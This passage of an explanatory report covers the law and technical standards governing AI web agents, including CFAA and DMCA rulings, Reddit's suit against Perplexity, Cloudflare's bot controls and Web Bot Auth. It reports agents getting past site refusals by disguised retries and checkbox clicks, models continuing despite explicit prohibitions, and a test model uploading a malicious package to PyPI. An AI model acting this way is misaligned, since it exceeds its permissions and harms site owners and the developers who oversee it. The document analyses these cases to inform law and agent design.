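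EFF's comparison with an ordinary browser works well for who sends the request, but less well for who decides what to do on the site, since Google doesn't choose which button a Chrome user clicks. Amazon also has a reasonable interest in knowing when software is spending its customers' money, especially if Amazon has to deal with the mistakes. But that interest doesn't make the software's developer a hacker, and the judges noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

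### Agents that run on the company's own servers

Unlike Comet, many agents send requests from the developer's computers. These include hosted browser agents and user-triggered fetchers such as ChatGPT-User. If a hosted agent searched for the kettle, the developer's machine would contact Amazon's server, which would change the result of the first step in the Ninth Circuit's reasoning.

Wilson Sonsini advises developers to avoid connecting their own systems directly to the sites their agents visit. Cooley also sees more legal risk for agents that do not go through the user's computer (*Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026).

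A company with a hosted agent could still argue that the user is responsible. In comments on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman recalls the *Cablevision* case, in which the court held that customers of a remote video-recording service made the copies when they pressed the record button, even though the company owned the machines. A court might treat a hosted browser the same way, although the company has much less to decide when a customer presses "record" than when a user asks an agent to "find me a cheap kettle".

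Even if a court found that the developer had accessed the site, the site's owner would still have to show that the access was unauthorized. ZwillGen explains that many scraping cases under the CFAA depend on whether a system is open to the public or restricts who can enter. A developer therefore probably has a better defence when its fetcher opens a public news article than when its hosted agent works in a password-protected account. The outcome is less clear when a page is public but a firewall blocks the fetcher by name.

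The Ninth Circuit's approach could produce odd results. Two agents could use the same model and click the same buttons, yet different people could be responsible because one browser ran on a laptop and the other in a data centre. The approach also gives developers a reason to run agents on users' machines, where website owners find them hardest to distinguish from people.

Some incidents have no user to hold responsible. When Claude Mythos 5 uploaded its malicious package to PyPI, Anthropic was running the test. But the CFAA requires intentional access, and Anthropic had not intended the model to connect to the internet or attack a real company. A court would have to decide whether intending to run the test was enough, which was not an issue in the Amazon case. The same problem could arise with a public product if a model got past a login that neither its user nor its developer wanted it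 to pass.

### Robots.txt and the copyright rule on access controls

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. A measure qualifies if it normally requires a visitor to supply information or go through some process, with the copyright owner's authority, to reach the work. Circumventing means avoiding, bypassing or disabling the measure without that authority. A site owner therefore has to show that the barrier controlled access and that somebody got around it.

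Ziff Davis, the publisher of PCMag, claimed that OpenAI circumvented an access control by ignoring robots.txt. Its sites had used the file to disallow GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, and it alleged that GPTBot collected their articles anyway. Sidney Stein, a federal judge in New York, dismissed the claim on December 15, 2025, comparing robots.txt to a "keep off the grass" sign (Stein, 2025, *Opinion & Order*). He reasoned that the file does not control access, because a crawler can open a disallowed page without supplying anything or going through any process. Even if the file did control access, ignoring it would not be circumvention, which requires an act more like decrypting a file or breaking into a computer.

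Ziff Davis cited a 2007 case, *Healthcare Advocates*, in which a court had treated robots.txt as an access control. Stein answered that robots.txt had stopped people from viewing pages in that case, because the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, would not display a site whose robots.txt file disallowed the archive. The 2007 court had also warned against applying its conclusion to robots.txt in general.

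Ziff Davis had also asked to add allegations about OpenAI's understanding of robots.txt, industry practice and changes to GPTBot. Stein refused in a separate order.

The claim concerned a training crawler, but Stein's reasoning is about what robots.txt does, so it should also apply to a fetcher triggered by a user's question. Companies that ignore robots.txt may still infringe copyright by copying what they fetch. Stein's decision rejects only the separate claim that opening the page was illegal, and other judges don't have to follow it.

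### Reddit's trap post

Reddit's suit against Perplexity, filed in October 2025, concerns a barrier that does stop programs. Google's SearchGuard system uses CAPTCHAs and background checks to keep automated visitors out of its search results, which include extracts from Reddit posts under a licensing agreement between Google and Reddit.

Reddit alleges that three companies, SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy, disguised their software as ordinary people to scrape these results. It claims they obtained almost three billion results pages containing Reddit material in two weeks of July 2025. Reddit compares them to bank robbers who can't get into the vault, so they attack the armoured truck. The fourth defendant is Perplexity, which SerpApi listed as a customer.

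Reddit created a trap post to test whether Perplexity was using scraped results, a method it likens to catching a thief with marked banknotes. According to the complaint, as quoted in Daring Fireball's *Reddit Files Lawsuit Accusing ‘Data Scraper’ Companies of Stealing Its Information* (2025), Google's crawler could access the post, but it "was not otherwise accessible anywhere on the internet". The post appeared in Perplexity's results within hours.

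If Reddit's description is accurate, the trap is good evidence that the text reached Perplexity through Google. A page that only Google can open rules out most innocent explanations, much as Cloudflare's secret domains did. But the trap doesn't show which company took the text from Google's results or how it got past SearchGuard.

Reddit also says Perplexity's citations of Reddit increased forty-fold after Reddit sent it a cease-and-desist letter. This is weaker evidence, because Perplexity might have gained users or changed how it cited its sources, and a citation doesn't show where the text came from.

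In January 2026, Perplexity asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that merely buying scraped data can't violate section 1201, and that a long "daisy chain" separated it from any wrongdoing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Blasts Reddit’s ‘Daisy Chain’ Site-Scraping Claims* (2026).

On July 31, the court let most of Reddit's section 1201 claims go ahead. The defendants had argued that SearchGuard can't control access to text that any human visitor may read. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) reports that the court compared SearchGuard to facial recognition that opens a house's door only for residents. A measure can therefore control access even if it keeps out only programs. The court also found it plausible that Perplexity itself had circumvented SearchGuard, because Reddit alleged that Perplexity set the parameters and ran the queries.

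This matters for companies that buy search results or remote browsing from a supplier, since outsourcing the workaround may not protect them from liability. The model's own actions may also matter little. If Reddit is right, Perplexity's model may only have called a search tool and received text, with no sign that anybody had got past a CAPTCHA, but Perplexity would still have chosen to use such a supplier.

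At this stage, however, the court had to assume that Reddit's allegations were true. Reddit still has to prove them.

Google had less success with its own suit against SerpApi over the same system. On July 20, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in California dismissed Google's section 1201 claims. The dismissal is permanent for search results that contain no copyrighted material, according to PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy*. Loeb & Loeb explain that Google had not given enough detail about its licences, whereas Reddit described licence terms that required Google to protect Reddit's content. The Next Web reports that Google plans to file an amended complaint.

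Perplexity dropped its plan to have the law firm Proskauer Rose defend it in Reddit's case after Reddit raised concerns about the firm's past work for Reddit, according to Law360's *Proskauer Won't Rep Perplexity In Reddit Data-Scraping Suit*. Reddit faces antitrust counterclaims over its agreement with Google. The counterclaims allege that Bing, DuckDuckGo and other search engines lost access to Reddit in July 2024, six months before SearchGuard was introduced (Rijo, 2026, *Reddit faces antitrust counterclaims over $60m Google-only crawler deal*).

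### Paywalls, checkboxes and disguised browsers

A server-side paywall fits section 1201's definition well, because a reader must supply a subscriber's login to receive the article. An agent would clearly risk liability if it used a stolen login or exploited a server fault to avoid the check, but probably not if it used its own user's subscription.

A client-side paywall is harder to classify, because the server has already sent the article to a visitor who hasn't subscribed, and an overlay hides it. The newspapers' suit against Brave may test whether that overlay counts as an access control. However, Brave's setting, which users switch on to avoid paywalls, looks more deliberate than an agent's ordinary way of reading a page.

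Disguise may also help support a claim of circumvention. Reddit alleged that SerpApi used false user agent strings and proxies, which hide where a request comes from, and the court accepted these allegations as part of a plausible claim. A site owner could try the same argument against an agent that returns under another name after a firewall blocks it. The argument would be much weaker against an agent that ignored robots.txt but gave its real name.

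Section 1201 protects copyrighted works, not websites in general. ChatGPT agent clicked Cloudflare's checkbox in July 2025 to use a link converter, and there may have been no protected work behind the checkbox. For the same reason, section 1201 might not cover a CAPTCHA on a sign-up page, even if the site's owner plainly wanted to keep programs out.

### Contract, trespass and the user's own risk

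Site owners can also sue for breach of contract if their terms prohibit automated access. Such a claim is simplest when someone has an account and has accepted the terms, as Amazon's customers have. It is less clear that a fetcher's developer agrees to any terms when the fetcher opens a public page.

Trespass to chattels is a claim that someone interfered with another person's property, in this case a server. Reddit's separate suit against Anthropic, filed in a California state court in June 2025, includes both kinds of claim.

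Some state-law claims fail because federal copyright law already covers the complaint. Stein dismissed Ziff Davis's claim that OpenAI had unjustly enriched itself with Ziff Davis's articles. The court in Reddit's case against Perplexity dismissed similar claims, but it kept a claim that the defendants had conspired to circumvent SearchGuard, because an agreement to circumvent is different from copying.

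The Ninth Circuit's decision may encourage websites to pursue their own users. Mike Masnick of Techdirt, as summarised by HaystackID, warned that platforms could send users demand letters, much as record companies once sued their customers. The judges wanted to spare users from criminal liability, but they named the user as the one who accesses the site, and so identified the person an owner might sue. Goldman adds that if websites rely more on contractual barriers, people could unknowingly incur serious liability by not checking a site's terms. He also acknowledges that owners need some legal way to keep out hostile traffic.

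A user sued over an agent's conduct might want to show that the model chose the workaround without being asked. HaystackID says much of the evidence, including the agent's record of its actions, may be on the developer's servers. Amazon can demand relevant records from Perplexity because Perplexity is a party to its case. If Amazon sued a Perplexity customer instead, either side would probably need a subpoena to get those records, and Perplexity might already have deleted them under its ordinary retention schedule.

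## What would make an agent stop at a refusal, and what would that cost?

Lawsuits over agents' visits can take years. During 2026, network companies and standards bodies worked on quicker remedies. Site owners now have finer controls over AI visitors, and agents have a way to prove which company runs them. These measures work best on agents that identify themselves, so stopping an agent that looks like an ordinary browser depends much more on its developer.

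### Cloudflare's controls for site owners

On July 1, 2026, Cloudflare introduced separate controls for three kinds of AI traffic. In *Your site, your rules*, Lee and Becker define Search as collecting or indexing pages to answer questions about them later, Training as taking content to train or fine-tune a model, and Agent as automated behaviour on a person's behalf, usually in real time. Agent covers fetchers such as ChatGPT-User and models that drive a browser. Site owners on every plan, including the free one, can allow each kind, block it everywhere or block it only on pages with ads. The newspaper in the flood-defence example could admit search crawlers that bring it readers and keep agents off articles that carry ads.

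Lee and Becker also announced new defaults for September 15. New sites would block Training and Agent visitors on pages with ads. Sites that blocked Training would also block Googlebot, Applebot and Bingbot, because Google, Apple and Microsoft each use one crawler for both search and training. Chowdhury describes this plan, but Cloudflare changed it before it took effect.

In August, Lee wrote in *Say it once* that new customers who earn money from ads would start with a milder Training setting called Disallow, and that other new customers would start with no blocks. According to Rijo (2026), in *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training*, the version released on September 15 adds a no-training request to robots.txt and blocks the training-only crawlers of Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, but still admits the mixed-use crawlers of Google, Apple and Microsoft.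 Cloudflare's *robots.txt setting*, a documentation page updated on October 8, confirms that the network block does not apply to mixed-use crawlers.

Owners who choose Disallow therefore have to trust those three companies not to train on the pages they collect. Southern (2026) reports in *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* that Google and Apple honour such requests. Microsoft aims to support the robots.txt rule in early 2027. Owners can choose Block instead, but since September that has also blocked Googlebot, so they risk losing their place in Google's results.

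The default for agents is less clear. Blaze Commerce, which sells services to online shops, reports in *What changed in Cloudflare on September 15, 2026* that new ad-funded sites block Agent traffic on pages with ads, as do existing sites that had switched on Cloudflare's older "Block AI bots" option. Lee's August post gives ad-funded sites a Training default but does not mention one for agents.

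Lee also addressed conflicts between a site's robots.txt and its firewall, which some crawlers treat as grounds to ignore the file or try to bypass the block. Cloudflare now offers to write robots.txt from the owner's firewall settings so that the two match. A developer can then no longer justify a workaround by arguing that the file allowed the visit and the block was probably a mistake.

The generated file is still vague about research agents. Cloudflare has a signal called "ai-input" for feeding a page into a model to answer a live question, but its standard file sets only the signals for search and training. Under the file's terms, omitting a signal neither grants nor restricts permission. The file also sets "use=reference", which covers indexing, excerpts and links, while summarising a page comes under the more permissive "use=full". A chatbot that summarised the flood-defence article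 would therefore go beyond "use=reference" without violating "ai-input", the signal that most directly describes what it was doing.

Blocking agents also requires recognising them. The Agent control can easily stop ChatGPT-User, which identifies itself, but it will often miss a browser agent that looks like Chrome.

### How an agent proves who runs it

Web Bot Auth is a method for signing an agent's requests so that a website can check which company operates it. It works as follows:

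1. The operator creates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which it publishes at a standard address on its own website.
2. When the agent requests a page, its software uses the private key to sign parts of the request. It also adds the address of the operator's website.
3. The newspaper's server, or the firewall in front of it, fetches the public key from that website and can save it for later visits.
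4. The server checks the signature against the key and the request. If they match, it applies whatever rule the newspaper has set for that operator.

In Chowdhury's implementation, the signature covers the requested address, expires within five minutes and includes a number that works only once, so a scraper that copied a signed request could not reuse it. The whole exchange, including checks of the site's terms and any payment, added at most 0.65 milliseconds per request, so the delay is unlikely to deter many sites.

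A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, adopted Web Bot Auth on September 1, 2026 and intends to make it a standard. Some products already sign their requests, as ChatGPT agent did in August 2025.

A valid signature shows that the request came from someone with the operator's private key. Any scraper can call itself ChatGPT-User, but it can't produce OpenAI's signature. The signature does not show who the user is or that the operator has permission to visit. An operator can sign a statement of purpose, but as Chowdhury points out, the signature proves who made the statement, not that it is true.

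Signing is also voluntary. People's browsers don't sign their requests, so a site can't use a missing signature to tell an agent disguised as Chrome from a person using Chrome. But signing can give developers more reason to identify their agents honestly. Many sites that refuse an unverified agent admit Anthropic's verified fetcher, and a signature could help a small developer get the same treatment if sites accept signatures from companies they don't know.

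A site may also need to distinguish between people who use the same agent. If one customer of a hosted agent tries stolen passwords on a shop's login page, blocking the operator shuts out all its other customers. Cloudflare proposed a remedy in November, in Becker's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026). Rijo (2026) explains in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* that a "Hashed User ID" lets a site act against a single account behind a shared agent. Cloudflare also announced a coalition, Trusted Agent Delegation, to take its proposals to standards bodies, but did not name the members. Becker's paper mainly concerns hosted agents, such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots, and treats agents on a user's own machine separately.

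Chowdhury proposes something similar for subscribers. The agent would carry a token that works for only one operator and one permission, such as reading premium articles. A newspaper would know that the agent belonged to a subscriber, but not which one. This would suit Le Monde, whose chief technology officer wants to recognise subscribers' assistants.

### Agreeing on what a site allows

Another IETF group, AI Preferences, is working on a common vocabulary for preferences about how automated systems may use a page, and a way to state them in robots.txt and in the headers sent with each page. By September 2026, the vocabulary was in its seventh revision. The draft on attaching preferences, revised in August, would update the robots.txt standard.

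The group's charter excludes enforcement and identity checks, so an agent could ignore the new preferences as easily as the old ones. A standard would still help developers who want to comply, and make it harder for others to claim that a site's wishes were unclear. Chowdhury gives AI training and search as examples of the purposes in the vocabulary. If the final version doesn't also cover pages fetched to answer a user's question, the disagreement over ChatGPT-User and robots.txt will continue.

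Several companies are developing their own standard for agents that deal with businesses. Sierra, a start-up led by OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, announced the Personal Agent Protocol on October 6, 2026. PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026) lists the other participants as Meta, Genesys, Instinct, Rocket, Shopify, Stripe and Walmart. Taylor expects the protocol to help companies tell bots from people and see what agents do on their sites, according to BriefTea's *Meta and Walmart Write the Rulebook for Shopping AI Agents*, a summary of a CNBC report.

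OpenAI and Anthropic had not joined when Sierra announced the protocol, despite Taylor's position at OpenAI. Dina (2026) points out in *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents* that Stripe and Shopify already take part in a rival protocol run by Visa. Developers may therefore have to support more than one protocol. Sierra's also seems more likely to help an agent buy groceries than read a newspaper, since its backers include Walmart, Shopify and Stripe. Retailers have no common policy either. PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026) reports that different retailers are deciding how, or whether, to let shopping agents in.

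### What developers can do

A developer can program the fetching software to stop at a refusal, teach the model to stop, or do both. Suppose the newspaper disallows an agent in robots.txt and its firewall also refuses the agent's requests. The fetching software could check robots.txt before every request and never retry a refused page under another name or through another network. This rule would work every time, whichever model used the software. If a programmed retry caused the behaviour that Cloudflare saw at Perplexity, the rule would have prevented it.

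But a rule in one tool doesn't cover the others. A model that also has a browser or can run its own code may be able to request the page that way. Software also can't easily tell whether a copy on another site is licensed or stolen.

A rule taught to the model, through training or a prompt, can apply to every tool and to situations that no programmer anticipated, but it is less reliable. In *AgentHeal*, most of one model's violations continued despite an explicit list of prohibitions. Such a rule also can't prevent a workaround that isn't visible to the model, as when a remote browser clears a CAPTCHA before the model receives the page.

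| Failure | Rule in the fetching software | Rule taught to the model |
|---|---|---|
| The software retries a refused page in disguise | Prevents it | Has no effect if the retry is automatic |
| The model requests a page that robots.txt disallows | Prevents it in that tool | Helps only if the model knows what the file says |
| The model opens the refused page with another tool | Prevents it only if every tool has the rule | Makes it less likely |
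| The model looks for a pirated copy | Prevents it only on sites the developer has listed | Makes it less likely |
| The page contains an article hidden by an overlay | Helps only if the software detects the overlay | Helps only if the model can tell that the text is for subscribers |

A sensible design for most products would use software to enforce robots.txt and identify the agent honestly, and leave the model to judge alternative sources. The developer would also have to reward the model in training for stopping honestly, since rewarding only correct answers can teach it to keep trying after a refusal.

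To report a refusal accurately, the model needs to be given the reason a page didn't open, which a general error code like Anthropic's doesn't include. The software could specify whether robots.txt disallowed the page, the firewall refused the request or the article requires a subscription. Clearer errors might also make models more likely to stop, as the explicit notice did in the server login experiment.

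The chatbot could then give the user a link to the newspaper's article and explain that the site doesn't admit AI agents. The user could open the article in a browser, and the newspaper would gain a reader. Ideally, the software would produce this message rather than the chatbot, because a chatbot's account of its fetches can be wrong.

By a rough estimate, an agent that always stopped at a refusal would often have fewer sources but would rarely have none. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* found that 21% of popular sites refused a request labelled ChatGPT-User. If an agent chooses three pages for each question, and each page has an independent 21% chance of refusing it, the agent would lose at least one page on about half of all questions and all three on less than 1%.

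An agent that stops at refusals would probably have more trouble with news. In Zyte's survey, 64% of newspapers named at least one AI crawler in a Disallow rule. If the same share refused the agent, each independently, it would lose all three pages about 26% of the time. Newspapers covering the same story may have similar policies, which would make this more common. A developer whose agent stopped might also lose users to competitors whose agents continued past refusals. Anthropic has accepted some of this risk by promising that Claude-User will obey robots.txt.

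### Paying for a page

Some sites refuse a request with code 402 and a price, and the agent's software can then pay and ask again. Cloudflare has been testing its version, Pay Per Crawl, since July 2025. A year later, Cloudflare began an experiment with Ceramic.ai and You.com that pays publishers when their content appears in an answer. Chowdhury explains that the number of fetches is a poor measure of what a page is worth.

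Payment companies are also preparing for agents. American Express, Mastercard, Visa and Stripe support the x402 Foundation, a nonprofit that maintains an open protocol for payments made by software, according to *Visa, Stripe join AI protocol project* (Dautner, 2026).

Prices could be low for individual users and still add up for developers. Chowdhury's sample terms charge an agent one cent for a premium article. At that price, a report using forty articles would cost 40 cents, but a developer paying for a million such reports a day would owe $400,000 daily. Payment also works only if the publisher is willing to sell, and a disguised agent may still get the page for free.

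### Who gets shut out

Stricter blocking can also keep out visitors that site owners might have wanted. Parvez (2026), in *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*, notes that sites may block agents for security reasons or mistake them for scrapers. An agent asked to compare train times may be unable to open the timetable, even though the railway company would have served the user directly.

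Honestly labelled agents currently lose the most by stopping at refusals, since far more sites refuse a visitor labelled ChatGPT-User than the same software labelled Firefox. That gives developers an obvious reason to use the Firefox label. Lee and Becker want honestly labelled bots to get more access than disguised ones. Cloudflare's current policy only partly does this. It still blocks unverified bots by default, but since July 2026 verified bots have also needed the site owner to allow their category of traffic. Chowdhury proposes reserving subscriptions and paid articles for agents that sign their requests, which would give developers something they can't easily get through disguise.

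Publishers can lose visitors as well. PPC Land's *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training* cites research from Rutgers and Wharton in which news publishers that blocked AI crawlers through robots.txt lost roughly 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks. The same body of work gives a 23.1% loss in monthly visits, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The research concerns crawlers, and blocking user-triggered fetchers may have a different effect.

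Archives and researchers risk being blocked because publishers can use robots.txt to exclude crawlers by name but not by purpose. Chowdhury cites an audit of 14,000 websites by Longpre and colleagues, who warn that publishers trying to keep out commercial training crawlers also block archives and researchers. Cloudflare's standard file, for example, disallows CCBot, the crawler of Common Crawl, a nonprofit that maintains a public archive of web pages that historians may need in twenty years.

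Publishers can reply that AI developers train on Common Crawl's collection, and that an agent can read an archived copy of an article the publisher has refused to give it. A site that lets archives in may therefore still end up supplying the AI companies and agents it refused. Chowdhury's terms would let a site admit archives while refusing or charging training crawlers, but the site would have to trust the archives to keep AI companies from copying their collections.

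Finally, a few network companies have great influence over which agents can use the web. Lee and Becker describe losing trusted status across all the sites behind Cloudflare as "a deterrent with teeth". That risk makes good behaviour worthwhile for a large AI company. But a mistake by one network company could also cut a small developer off from much of the web, including sites whose owners had never considered its agent. Cloudflare can reply that owners choose its services and can change the settings, though many will presumably keep the defaults.

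The September changes illustrate this influence. In July, Cloudflare planned to block Googlebot on sites that refused AI training. By September, it had settled on an approach that its *Have it both ways* (2026) presents as a model shared with Apple, Google and Microsoft. The result is probably better for sites that need search traffic, but four large companies set the terms.

Identifying everyone also reduces privacy. Lee and Becker acknowledge that their system of trust may not extend beyond "users who can afford to be identifiable". They suggest exploring methods such as private rate limiting, which could limit the number of visits without revealing who the visitors are.

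Open standards would reduce the dependence on Cloudflare. Chowdhury's system runs on a site's own server, so a newspaper could check signatures and set prices without sending its traffic through a network company. But the system can't make a scraper sign its requests, so a small newspaper would probably still need to buy detection of disguised agents from a company that sees traffic across many sites.
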